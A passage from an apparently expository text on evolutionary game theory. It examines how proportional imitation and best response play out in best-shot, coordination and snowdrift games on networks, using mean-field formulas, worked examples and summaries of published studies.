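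All of these networks have links placed largely at random, and the speed can be very different on other networks. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, each linked to the person on either side, and all but one contribute. Only the two contributors next to a non-contributor can stop, and each of them observes their non-contributing neighbor half the time. With c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the ring loses one contributor every 20 rounds on average, so contribution lasts for about 20,000 rounds. The formula predicts that the number of contributors will fall from 999 to one in fewer than 300 rounds. The shape of a connected network can therefore greatly delay the end of contribution, but it can't prevent it.

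Cimini and colleagues conclude that the failure to reach an equilibrium comes from the imitation rule rather than the network. The payoffs and the choice of whom to copy also matter. In Mazzoli and Sánchez's *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (2017), players earn more for every neighbour who chooses the opposite action, and proportional imitation usually kept both actions in use. If players in the best-shot game could copy strangers, a non-contributor who earned 0 might copy a contributor who earned 1 − c. According to Cimini's calculations, copying errors sustain contribution only if they are more likely than c.

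### The loss in payoffs

Once imitation has ended all contribution, every player gets 0, the lowest possible payoff in the best-shot game. If everyone contributed, each player would get 1 − c, even though most of the contributions would be unnecessary.

Any equilibrium would be better than no contribution. On Boncinelli and Pin's 20-player network, for instance, even the worst equilibrium gives an average payoff of 0.8 when c = 0.5.

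Cimini also gives a mean-field formula for the average payoff at any share of contributors. If every player has degree k, it is

1 − cρ − (1 − ρ)^(k+1)

The term cρ is the average cost. The last term is the probability that a player gets no benefit, which happens only if neither the player nor any of the k neighbours contributes. Together with the formula for the decline, this gives the following figures for k = 4, c = 0.5 and q = 0.1.

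| Round | Share contributing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 27% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 8% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 0.00 |

The average payoff rises slightly over the first five rounds, from 0.719 to 0.725. With half the population contributing, most contributors have a neighbour who also contributes, so they can stop without losing the benefit. At first, the contribution costs they save outweigh the losses of the few players left with no contributing neighbour.

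Contributors keep copying neighbours who don't contribute, even once their own contributions are needed. A contributor compares 1 − c with a neighbour's payoff of 1 whether or not anyone else nearby contributes, so the probability of copying that neighbour stays at c. After about 33 rounds, the average payoff falls below the 0.5 that everyone would earn if they all contributed.

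## Where imitation leads in the coordination game

In the coordination game, imitation can either spread adoption or end it. A non-adopter earns 0 whatever its neighbours do, so the direction of copying depends on the adopters' payoffs. Non-adopters may copy a neighbour who gains from adopting, and adopters who lose from it may copy a non-adopting neighbour. In the best-shot game, copying can only reduce contribution.

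An adopter earns more when more neighbours adopt. Adoption therefore tends to spread where it is already common and to shrink where it is rare.

### The tipping point

Let ρ be the share of adopters and k̄ the average degree. Under the mean-field approximation, an adopter expects k̄ρ adopting neighbours and a payoff of alpha × k̄ρ − c. Suppose this is positive. A player who revises then starts adopting if they are a non-adopter (probability 1 − ρ), look at an adopter (probability ρ) and copy them (probability equal to the adopter's payoff divided by Φ). If the payoff is negative, the same product gives the rate at which adopters stop. When a share q of the players revise in each round, one equation covers both cases:

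dρ/dt = q ρ (1 − ρ) (alpha k̄ ρ − c) / Φ

The last bracket is zero when the share of adopters is

c / (alpha × k̄)

At this tipping point, adopters break even and the share of adopters stays the same. If the share is even slightly higher, adoption spreads until everyone adopts, and if it is even slightly lower, adoption dies out.

The outcome therefore depends on ρ₀, the share of players who adopt at the start. Adoption spreads when alpha is larger than c/(k̄ρ₀). With c = 0.5, an average degree k̄ of 9 and half the players adopting at first, the critical alpha is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111. An adopter then starts with 4.5 adopting neighbours on average, which gives a payoff of 0.04 if alpha is 0.12 and −0.05 if alpha is 0.10.

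Such small payoffs make the change slow at first. With alpha = 0.12, q = 0.1 and a maximum degree of 20, the share takes about 370 rounds to rise from 50% to 99%.

Under this approximation, adoption dies out if it starts with very few adopters. Because alpha is smaller than c, the tipping point is always above 1/k̄. With an average degree of 9, adoption dies out whenever fewer than one player in nine adopts at the start.

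### Gains that imitators miss

Cimini also calculates the average payoff, ρ(alpha k̄ρ − c). If everyone adopts, this is alpha k̄ − c, which is positive when alpha exceeds c/k̄, or 0.056 in the example. But if half the players adopt at first, adoption spreads only when alpha exceeds 0.111. Between these values, nobody ends up adopting and the payoff is 0, although the average payoff would be positive if everyone adopted.

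| Alpha | Tipping point | Outcome if half adopt at first | Average payoff if everyone adopted | Average payoff reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none (above 100%) | nobody adopts | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 69% | nobody adopts | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 56% | nobody adopts | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 46% | everyone adopts | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 | 28% | everyone adopts | 1.30 | 1.30 |

At alpha = 0.10, adopters lose 0.05 on average at the start and more as others give up, so stopping makes sense for the typical adopter. The group loses because too few people adopt at once. With more initial adopters, this happens over a smaller range of alpha. If 90% adopt at first, the critical alpha falls to 0.062, close to the 0.056 at which universal adoption becomes worthwhile.

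### Whether the end state is an equilibrium

Cimini concludes that proportional imitation leads to Nash equilibria in the coordination game. This holds whenever adoption dies out, but universal adoption is an equilibrium only if alpha exceeds c divided by the smallest degree in the network.

If all players have the same degree, the approximation supports the conclusion, because adoption then spreads only if alpha exceeds c/(k̄ρ₀), which is more than the c/k̄ needed for universal adoption to be an equilibrium. If degrees differ, some players may have too few neighbours to benefit even when everyone else adopts.

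At alpha = 0.12, a player needs at least five adopting neighbours to gain from adopting, because four bring in only 0.48 and the cost is 0.5. On a random network with an average degree of 9, about 5.5% of players have four neighbours or fewer. Once everyone has adopted, these players make a net loss, and someone with a single neighbour earns −0.38. They would all do better by stopping, but they keep adopting because there is no non-adopter left to copy.

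The outcome is still close to an equilibrium. On a large random network of this kind, the procedure for finding the largest equilibrium removes about 6.3% of the players, namely the 5.5% with too few neighbours and a few others who relied on them.

Fewer players lose by adopting when alpha is higher, but some may still lose. At alpha = 0.20, only the 0.6% of players with two neighbours or fewer would gain by stopping. But in a random network of 10,000 players, about 11 have exactly one neighbour. Because the model requires alpha to be smaller than c, these players always lose by adopting, so universal adoption is never an equilibrium in such a network.

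### Players with many neighbours

The simple approximation uses only the average degree, so it leaves out hubs, the players who gain most from adopting and whom others are most likely to see. The refined version accounts for hubs by treating each degree separately. Θ is now the probability that the player at the end of a randomly chosen link adopts.

Links lead to well-connected players more often than to others. Let Θ₂ be the number of adopting neighbours that an adopter found by following a random link can expect to have. Such an adopter expects to earn alpha × Θ₂ − c, and Cimini obtains

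dΘ/dt = q Θ (1 − Θ) (alpha Θ₂ − c) / Φ

Adoption now spreads if alpha is larger than c/Θ₂. If the initial adopters are chosen at random, Θ₂ starts at ρ₀ times the average squared degree divided by the average degree. Squaring the degrees gives hubs a large weight. For example, if half the players have 2 neighbours and half have 16, the average degree is 9, but the average squared degree is 130. If c = 0.5 and half the players adopt at first, the critical alpha is 0.069 instead of 0.111.

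On scale-free networks, the largest degree grows with the number of players. In the networks Cimini and colleagues simulated, the smallest degree is 3, the largest is capped at the square root of the number of players, and the share of players with degree k is proportional to k^(−2.5). On these networks, Θ₂ starts at about ρ₀ times the square root of the product of the smallest and largest degrees. The table shows the resulting critical alpha when c = 0.5 and half the players adopt at first.

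| Players | Cap on degree | Average degree | Critical alpha from the average degree | Critical alpha from the refined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.4 | 0.156 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 8.1 | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 0.118 | 0.018 |

The refined critical alpha falls towards zero as the network grows because, for any positive alpha, the largest hubs eventually have enough adopting neighbours to gain, and other players then copy them. But the fall is slow, and dividing the critical alpha by ten takes 10,000 times as many players.

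Copying hubs can be a bad idea for players with far fewer neighbours, who earn much less from the same action. With a million players and alpha = 0.03, the refined version predicts that everyone adopts. A hub with 1,000 neighbours would then earn 29.5, but a player with three would earn −0.41. The average payoff would be about −0.24, lower than if nobody adopted.

### What the simulations found

In their simulations of the coordination game, Cimini and colleagues again set c to 0.5 and started with half the players adopting. On random networks with an average degree of 9, the final share of adopters jumped from none to all as alpha rose, as the theory predicts. The jump came somewhat below the theoretical threshold of 0.111, and the difference shrank on networks with a higher average degree.

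The refined version may explain part of this difference. On a random network, the average squared degree divided by the average degree is k̄ + 1, which lowers the critical alpha from 0.111 to 0.100. Adding 1 matters less when the average degree is high.

In networks with few links, the final share stayed well below 100% even at a high alpha, because these networks were split into separate parts. With 1,000 players, this typically happens when the average degree is below about 7. Players without neighbours keep their initial action, and adoption easily dies out in small, sparsely linked groups.

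On scale-free networks, adoption did begin at a lower alpha as the number of players increased. But Cimini and colleagues found that adoption rose gradually, whereas the refined version predicts a jump to universal adoption. Over a range of alpha, the simulations ended in states that were not Nash equilibria, with only some players adopting. Universal adoption becomes an equilibrium on these networks only when alpha exceeds 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

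In a mixed state, everyone can stop switching only if each adopter next to a non-adopter earns exactly 0. If such an adopter earns more than 0, the non-adopter may copy the adopter, while an adopter who earns less may copy the non-adopter. The number of adopters can therefore stay near an intermediate level while individuals keep switching.

The seven friends from the earlier example show how this can happen, again with alpha = 0.3 and c = 0.5. Suppose they start from the largest equilibrium, in which the original five have the program, and Fred (a friend of Eve and Gina) and Gina (a friend of Fred only) do not.

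Eve earns 0.4 from her three adopting friends, so Fred may copy her. He then earns −0.2, because Gina still hasn't installed the program. Gina has no reason to copy Fred while he is losing, but he may now copy her and drop the program. Later he may see Eve doing well and install it again. Fred keeps switching forever, because the original five always earn more than 0 and Gina never sees a successful adopter. With Φ = 1.2, each time Fred revises his choice, he installs the program with probability 1/6 if he doesn't have it and drops it with probability 1/12 if he does. He therefore has it about two thirds of the time. His average payoff is about −0.13, but he would earn 0 if he never installed it.

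Adoption rose over a wider range of alpha when hubs, the well-connected players, were mostly linked to one another. The hubs could support each other's adoption at a low alpha, while players with few links, who were mostly neighbours of similar players, needed a higher one. The rise was sharper when hubs were mostly linked to players with few neighbours.

Differences in taste can also keep both actions in use. In Mazzoli and Sánchez's coordination game, players gain from every neighbour they match but earn more from their own preferred action. Proportional imitation led to mixed outcomes on random networks only when the two preferences were about equally common, but on scale-free networks it did so for almost every combination of preferences and payoffs tested.

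All these networks have links placed largely at random. On a more regular network, the tipping point can be entirely wrong. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, alpha is 0.3, c is 0.5, and all but one adopt. The formula gives a tipping point of 83%, so everyone should adopt. But each adopter next to the non-adopter has only one adopting neighbour and earns −0.2, which is less than the non-adopter earns. These adopters may therefore copy the non-adopter, who never copies them. The same is true at every later boundary between adopters and non-adopters, so adoption shrinks until nobody adopts, even though universal adoption is an equilibrium in which everyone earns 0.1.

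### Copying the highest earner

A proportional imitator sees one random neighbour at a time, which is why Fred keeps changing his mind. Under another common rule, players copy the action of whoever earned the most among themselves and all their neighbours. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, studied this rule with one player revising at a time and players keeping their current action in a tie. Such a population always settles if every player earns more from a neighbour who matches their action than from one who doesn't, whichever action they take.

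The key step in the argument is that new adopters can lead a player to adopt but never discourage one from adopting. When more people adopt, no adopter's payoff falls and no non-adopter's payoff rises. So if the highest earner around a player is an adopter, the highest earner will still be an adopter after others adopt.

The coordination game with payoff (alpha × mᵢ − c) × xᵢ also has this property, although non-adopters gain nothing from matching. Under imitation, Fred copies Eve and stays with the program because she remains the highest earner he can see. Gina stays out. None of the seven friends switches again, even though Fred earns −0.2 and would do better by dropping the program. These convergence results show only that players stop switching under their own rule, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium.

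Riehl and colleagues use the same property to study rewards for adopting. If a settled population receives such rewards, nobody who adopts ever stops, and the population settles at the same new state whatever order players revise in. The rewards have no effect on imitators unless someone is already adopting, because otherwise they have nobody to copy.

In *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022) extended the convergence result to populations that mix imitators and best responders. They proved that, on any network, a mixed population settles with probability 1 if players revise in random order and everyone has coordination payoffs. The result also holds if some players copy the highest earner only when this would raise their own payoff.

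The proof constructs an order of revisions that always ends with every player content with their action. Suppose the first few players are content, and the next player revises and starts adopting. The only change the earlier players can now want is to start adopting too, so after a limited number of switches they are all content again. The same reasoning applies if the next player stops adopting. Adding players one by one eventually makes everyone content, and a random order will contain the required sequence sooner or later. The proof gives little indication of how long this takes, since the sequence has eight revisions for three players but 328,450 for 100.

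A fixed order might never contain that sequence. Sakhaei and colleagues give the example of three people in a circle who each copy the next person, regardless of payoffs. Suppose the first and third start as adopters and the second does not. If they revise in turn, they return to those starting choices after six revisions. This rule has the property used in the proof, so the property alone can't guarantee that a population settles under every order.

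It is known only for certain networks whether a mixture of best responders and people who copy the highest earner could also cycle under some fixed order. In *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, Hasheminejad and Ramazi (2023) assume that any match pays a player more than any mismatch, and prove that mixed populations on lines and rings settle under every order in which each player keeps getting chances to revise. For a line, the proof counts runs of neighbouring players who take the same action. A player who matches all their neighbours never switches, so no new run can appear inside an existing one. The result also holds for trees in which players with more than two neighbours are at least three links apart.

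If matching does not always pay, people who copy the highest earner may never settle on an action, even without a network. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) studies populations in which everyone interacts with everyone else and different types of player have different payoffs. In a finite population, the share taking each action can fluctuate forever, but the paper proves that these fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows. In simulations with six types of player, they narrowed as the population increased from 40 to 320. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) proves the same for mixtures of imitators and best responders, including best responders who prefer the less common action.

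## Whether anti-coordination or local copying is to blame

Proportional imitation ends all contribution in the best-shot game on a fixed network. Cimini suspects that the game is the reason, since copying others seems a poor way to choose when the best choice is the opposite of theirs. But players in this model also copy the people they play with, which could be the cause instead. One can test the two explanations separately by keeping the anti-coordination game and letting players copy people they don't play with.

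### Imitation in a large mixed population

Suppose a very large population has no fixed links. Players meet at random to play, and a player who revises looks at a random member of the whole population. Let x be the share of players who take action A, and let π_A and π_B be the average payoffs from actions A and B.

A-players look at B-players exactly as often as B-players look at A-players. In some of these pairs the A-player earned more, and in others the B-player did. Because the probability of copying is proportional to the difference in payoffs, the flow towards A minus the flow towards B depends only on the average difference. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, this gives

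dx/dt = x (1 − x) (π_A − π_B)

This is the replicator equation for two actions. With more actions, the share xᵢ of each action changes at the rate xᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄), where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2020) shows that the replicator equation follows from proportional imitation when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

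The share x stops changing when only one action is left or when both actions have the same payoff. In an anti-coordination game, an action has a higher payoff when it is rare, so imitators increase the share of whichever action has become too rare.

The hawk-dove game is the classic example from biology. Two animals compete for food, and each can fight for it (hawk) or give way (dove). A hawk facing a dove takes all the food, two doves share it, and two hawks injure each other so badly that the food isn't worth it. Hawks therefore do well among doves and badly among hawks.

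The payoffs in the snowdrift game have the same order. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and each can shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car (defect). If either shovels, both get home, which is worth 1 to each. Shovelling costs 0.5, and two cooperators split this cost.

| | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stay in the car | 1 | 0 |

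If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator expects 0.75x + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 + 0.25x, and a defector expects x. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (0.5 − 0.75x)

The share of cooperators rises when it is below two thirds and falls when it is above. Any population that starts with both cooperators and defectors therefore ends up with two thirds cooperators.

This is also the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each driver shovels with probability 2/3 and neither can gain by changing that probability. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) gives a general formula for the share of cooperators in games of this kind: the gain from cooperating with a defector, divided by the sum of that gain and the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Here, shovelling next to a defector gains 0.5 and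 staying in the car next to a cooperator gains 0.25, so the share is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. Imitators therefore do reach an equilibrium in this anti-coordination game, although they average 0.67 there and would get 0.75 if everyone shovelled.

The replicator equation treats time as continuous, so it assumes only a few players revise at any moment. If many revise at once, they can overshoot the mixture. Bielawski and colleagues prove that for any two-action anti-coordination game, a slightly modified form of proportional imitation makes the population's path chaotic if the time steps are long enough. In this example, the unmodified rule keeps the mixture stable. When x changes in steps of δ × x(1 − x)(0.5 − 0.75x), the mixture becomes unstable only if δ is larger than 12, but δ cannot exceed 1 even if everybody revises in every round, because the probability of copying would then rise above 1.

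### The best-shot game among strangers

We can remove the network from the best-shot game in the same way. Suppose every player meets nine random others in each round and gets the benefit of 1 if they or any of the nine contribute. A player who revises looks at a random member of the whole population and applies proportional imitation with Φ = 1.

When a share ρ of the population contributes, a non-contributor meets no contributor with probability (1 − ρ)⁹ and earns 0. Otherwise, the non-contributor earns 1. A contributor always earns 1 − c. Contributors and non-contributors now copy each other:

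- A contributor who looks at a non-contributor stops with probability c, but only if that non-contributor earned 1.
- A non-contributor who earned 0 and looks at a contributor starts contributing with probability 1 − c.

If a share q of the players revise in each round, the share of contributors changes at the rate

dρ/dt = q ρ (1 − ρ) × [(1 − c)(1 − ρ)⁹ − c(1 − (1 − ρ)⁹)]

The square bracket simplifies to (1 − ρ)⁹ − c, so contribution settles where

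(1 − ρ)⁹ = c

The share of players who contribute is 22.6% when c = 0.1, about 7.4% when c = 0.5, and 1.2% when c = 0.9. When fewer players contribute, more non-contributors go without the benefit and copy a contributor. As contributions rise, nearly every non-contributor earns 1, so contributors copy them.

The condition also describes an equilibrium. When the chance that none of the nine others contributes equals c, contributing is worth exactly its cost, so nobody gains by switching. With c = 0.5, the average payoff at this equilibrium is only 0.5, the same as if everyone contributed, while a share of 28% would give 0.82. But even 0.5 is far better than the 0 that imitators end up with on a fixed network.

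The difference comes from whom players compare themselves with. On a fixed network, a contributor's neighbours always get the benefit, and a non-contributor who earned 0 has no contributing neighbour to copy. The table shows the resulting probabilities that a player switches after observing someone who took the other action.

| | Copying a random stranger | Copying a neighbour on a fixed network |
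|---|---|---|
| A contributor stops | c × (1 − (1 − ρ)⁹) | c |
| A non-contributor starts | (1 − c) × (1 − ρ)⁹ | 0 |

Among the five commuters, Ann could not go back to driving because none of her friends drove. If she could see Eve, who still drives and earns 0.5, she would copy Eve with probability 0.5 and so switch to driving, which is Ann's best response.

Players might also look at strangers a fraction s of the time and at neighbours otherwise. If everyone has nine neighbours, the square bracket becomes s(1 − ρ)⁹ − c under the mean-field approximation, so contribution survives only if s is larger than c. With c = 0.5, players have to look at strangers more than half the time. If they do so three quarters of the time, about 4.4% of them contribute.

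### Separate networks for playing and copying

In the examples so far, players who stopped copying their neighbours copied from the whole population instead. In Como and colleagues' model, players copy mostly within their own communities, such as age groups, but their payoffs depend on what the whole population does.

For a class of games that includes the snowdrift game among strangers, they prove that imitators reach a Nash equilibrium if both actions are in use at the start, a chain of contacts connects all the communities, and any two communities influence each other equally strongly. The proof also requires both actions to be in use at every equilibrium, which is true of the two-thirds mixture. Local imitation can therefore work in an anti-coordination game, as long as players don't get their payoffs from the same few people they copy.

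Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, made both networks local and varied how much they overlap. Each player has h partners in the game and g role models they can copy, and l people are both partners and role models. In one version, a random player gives up their action and copies a role model's, and is slightly more likely to copy a role model with a higher payoff. Biologists call this death-birth updating because it also describes neighbours competing to fill the place of an individual who has died.

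If no partner is also a role model, the population behaves as if it were fully mixed, and the snowdrift game again ends with two thirds cooperators. With overlap, a large population still follows a replicator equation, but with changed payoffs. A cooperator gets an extra amount σ (sigma) from meeting a defector, and the defector gets σ less. In a companion letter, Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, give the formula for σ. For the payoffs in the table above, it is

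σ = l × (0.75(g + 1) − 0.5) / (g²h − (g + 2)l)

and the share of cooperators is (0.5 + σ)/0.75. Suppose everyone has nine partners and nine role models.

| People who are both partner and role model | σ | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 71% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 80% |

Overlap between role models and partners helps cooperators in the snowdrift game, whereas in the best-shot game it eliminates contributors. Copying makes players resemble their role models, so if role models are also partners, cooperators meet other cooperators more often. This raises their payoff in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator earns 0.75 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector. It doesn't help contributors in the best-shot game, who earn 1 − c however many neighbours contribute.

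The revision rule also matters. Under death-birth updating, a player's role models compete with one another, and many don't play against each other. A contributor in the best-shot game under proportional imitation, however, always competes with someone who benefits from that contribution. When Ohtsuki and colleagues instead let a successful player's action replace that of a random neighbour, overlap helped cooperators in the snowdrift game only if the benefit was more than 1.5 times the cost.

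Whether selection favours cooperators depends heavily on the payoffs. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give each partner a benefit b, so defecting always earns more against any given partner. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperators only if b/c is larger than hg/l, which is impossible without overlap. In the snowdrift game, they find that cooperators can have the advantage even with no overlap, and that having more role models than partners helps them.

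*Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that players in models of group games usually copy only some of the people they play with, while players in most two-player models copy the same neighbours they play with.

### The snowdrift game on a lattice

In 2004, the biologists Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli simulated the snowdrift game on lattices, regular grids on which players play with their nearest neighbours and copy them through a form of proportional imitation. Over a wide range of costs of cooperation, fewer players cooperated than in a well-mixed population, and at high costs nobody did.

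Placing players on a lattice tends to reduce cooperation in the snowdrift and hawk-dove games. This was surprising because earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma had suggested that fixed neighbours help cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations on EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection, cooperators on a lattice form compact clusters where they mostly meet each other, which limits how much defectors can exploit them.

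Local copying can spread cooperation from a single cooperator among defectors. Suppose each player plays a snowdrift game with each of four neighbours and earns the sum of the payoffs. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, the cooperator earns 4 × 0.5 = 2, while each neighbour earns only 1, from its game with the cooperator. The neighbours may therefore copy the cooperator.

If the cost is 0.9, the cooperator earns only 0.4 while the neighbours still earn 1, so the cooperator may copy them and cooperation disappears. Yet in a mixed population with the same cost, a rare cooperator earns more than the average defector, and the share of cooperators settles at 18%. On the lattice, the cooperator can see only the four defectors who benefit from the shovelling.

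In the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator with k neighbours earns less than they do if the cost is above 1 − 1/k. This problem is worse in the best-shot game because a contributor gives each neighbour the full benefit available. A cooperator in the snowdrift game improves only one of a neighbour's k games, and that one game matters less as k grows. Groups of cooperators can do better than a lone one, so this threshold doesn't predict exactly when cooperation dies out in the simulations.

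In later simulations, published in 2009, Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez covered many two-player games, networks and revision rules. They found that the effect of fixed neighbours depends on the revision rule, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. Hauert and Doebeli's result therefore applies to the kind of imitation they simulated and does not show that a lattice harms cooperation in the snowdrift game under every rule. The increase from 67% to 80% under death-birth updating also suggests that the effect depends on the rule.

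### Copying the top earner when payoffs differ

Anti-coordination can cause problems for imitators even without a network. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) studies populations in which everyone plays with everyone else but people have different payoffs. One random player at a time copies the action of the highest earner in the population. If a cooperator and a defector share the top payoff, nobody switches.

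Fu and Ramazi analyse such populations with a graph whose horizontal axis shows n, the number of cooperators. Each type of player has one line for the payoff from cooperating and another for defecting. A line counts only if at least one player of that type is currently taking that action. If the highest line that counts is for cooperating, n can only rise at the next revision, and if it is for defecting, n can only fall.

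When n of 100 identical drivers cooperate in the snowdrift game, each cooperator earns 50 + 0.25n and each defector earns n. (For simplicity, the model lets players also play against themselves.) These payoffs are equal at n = 66⅔. When 66 drivers cooperate, cooperators earn 66.5 and defectors 66, so a defector switches. When 67 cooperate, defectors earn slightly more, so a cooperator switches back. The number of cooperators alternates between 66 and 67 forever. With 99 drivers, the payoffs are equal at exactly 66 cooperators, and the population settles there.

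These fluctuations involve one person at a time, but they can be much larger if payoffs differ. Fu and Ramazi give an example with 100 players of four types. The payoffs below follow from their payoff matrices.

| Type | Players | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 36.85 − 0.67n | 1.5n − 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 6.8n − 512 | 2n − 130 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 − 0.4n | 12.16 + 0.976n |
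| 4 | 64 | 95.635 − 1.25n | 2.495n − 130.94 |

Players of type 2 are coordinators and the others are anti-coordinators. Once the number of cooperators, n, is between 37 and 63, it stays there. When n is 37, at least one cooperator is of type 4, because the other types have only 36 members in total. This cooperator earns 49.4 and no defector can earn more than 48.3, so n cannot fall. When n is 63, there are 37 defectors, so at least one of them is of type 4. That defector earns 26.2 and no cooperator can earn more than 24.8, so n cannot rise. A cooperator and a defector cannot share the top payoff at any whole number in between, so the population never settles.

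Most of the time, n moves between 37 and 38, because a defector of type 3 earns the most when n is 38. It can rise further only if all five players of type 3 happen to be cooperating. When n reaches 46, defectors of type 1 earn the most, so n can reach 63 only if all 13 players of type 1 are cooperating too.

The same population can also settle. Suppose it starts with 35 cooperators: all type 1 and type 2 players and four of the five type 3 players. The fifth type 3 player defects and earns the most, so others start to copy this player and n falls. If a type 3 cooperator is left when n reaches 27, that player becomes the top earner. Defectors, most of them type 4, then start switching to cooperation, and n soon climbs into the range from 37 to 63.

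If no type 3 cooperator is left by then, n may keep falling to 15, where type 1 cooperators and type 3 defectors both earn 26.8 and nobody switches. The 64 type 4 players each earn about −94. Any of them would earn about 76 by cooperating, but they keep defecting because some top earners defect. The order in which players revise therefore determines whether the population settles or fluctuates, and settling can be much worse for most players.

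Fu and Ramazi prove that populations of only coordinators always settle, however much their payoffs differ. So do populations with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and mixtures of the two. If imitators of this kind keep fluctuating in a mixed population, some of them must therefore be anti-coordinators. This matches the convergence results for coordinating imitators on networks, and it means anti-coordination can keep imitators fluctuating even when they don't copy locally.

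Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's 2026 proof for growing populations implies that large fluctuations are mainly a problem of small populations. In their example with six types, the share taking one of the actions approaches 50.9%, where the highest payoff from one action equals the highest from the other. The proof also covers nonlinear payoffs. In an example from their work on mixtures of imitators and best responders, people repeatedly book and cancel flu shots, and imitators make up 69% of the population.

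A rough calculation for the 100-player example suggests why population size matters. For n to rise above 38, all five type-3 players must cooperate at once. If each cooperates about 37.5% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of this is about 0.7%. In a population ten times as large, all 50 type-3 players would have to cooperate at once, and the probability is less than 1 in 10²¹. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave open whether fluctuations also vanish when players have more than two actions.

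## What best response does in each game

A best responder who would gain by contributing can start even with no contributing neighbor to copy. If players revise one at a time, best response leads to a Nash equilibrium in both games, on every network and from any starting state.

### Why play settles

In the best-shot game, a best responder contributes only if no neighbour does. So when Ann starts contributing, none of her neighbours is contributing. None of them will start while she contributes, and she would stop only if one of them started. Since only one player moves at a time, Ann contributes from then on.

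A player who switches to contributing therefore never stops. Each player can switch at most twice, by stopping and later starting again, so n players make at most 2n switches. If everyone keeps getting chances to revise, play ends in an equilibrium.

Both switches occur in the example of the five commuters. Suppose all five drive at first. Ann stops driving first, because her friends drive. Bob then stops, because Eve still drives. Eve stops next, because Cindy and Dan drive. Now neither of Bob's friends drives, so he starts again, and the population has reached the equilibrium in which Bob, Cindy and Dan drive.

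In the coordination game, an adopter can later lose the neighbours who made adopting worthwhile, so this argument doesn't work. Here a potential function gives the proof. Bramoullé uses one, credited to the economist Peyton Young, for games in which each player plays the same two-person game with every neighbour. Let u(A, B) be the payoff from action A against a neighbour who takes action B, let n(AA) be the number of links between two A-players, and let n(BB) be the number between two B-players. The potential is

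[u(A, A) − u(B, A)] × n(AA) + [u(B, B) − u(A, B)] × n(BB)

Suppose a player with m neighbours on A and l neighbours on B switches from B to A. The switch creates m links between A-players and removes l links between B-players, so the potential changes by

m × [u(A, A) − u(B, A)] − l × [u(B, B) − u(A, B)]

The player's own payoff changes by the same amount, so every improving switch raises the potential. The population can therefore never return to an earlier state, and since there are finitely many states, the switching has to stop. The argument works for coordination games, where both square brackets are positive, and for anti-coordination games, where both are negative.

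In the file-sharing game, an adopter incurs the cost c once rather than once per link, so the potential is alpha times the number of links between adopters, minus c times the number of adopters. The table uses alpha = 0.3 and c = 0.5, starts from the state in which Ann, Bob and Cindy have the program, and follows two orders in which players could revise their choices.

| Switch | Adopters afterwards | Links between adopters | Potential |
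|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Bob, Cindy | 2 | −0.9 |
| First order: Eve installs it | Ann, Bob, Cindy, Eve | 4 | −0.8 |
| Dan installs it | all five | 6 | −0.7 |
| Second order: Bob drops it | Ann, Cindy | 1 | −0.7 |
| Ann drops it | Cindy | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cindy drops it | nobody | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Dan are content at the start, so the outcome depends on which of the other three revises first. If Eve goes first, everyone ends up with the program, and if Bob or Cindy goes first, nobody does. With a random order, everyone adopts with probability 1/3.

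The potential does not measure welfare. The total payoff is 1.1 when everyone adopts and 0 when nobody does, yet the potential is lower when everyone adopts. When Eve installs the program, she adds 0.1 to her own payoff and 0.3 each to Bob's and Cindy's, but the potential rises only by her own 0.1.

The best-shot game is not a sum of two-person games, but it also has a potential, the number of contributors minus twice the number of links between contributors. The potential rises by 1 when a player with no contributing neighbours starts contributing, and by at least 1 when a player with at least one contributing neighbour stops. In the commuter example, it rises from −7 to −2, −1, 2 and finally 3.

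### When everyone moves at once

If all players revise in the same round, the coordination game can cycle, just as the best-shot game did with the commuters. Suppose only Ann and Eve have the file-sharing program. Neither has an adopting friend, so both drop it. Bob, Cindy and Dan each have two adopting friends, so they install it. The two groups swap again in every later round.

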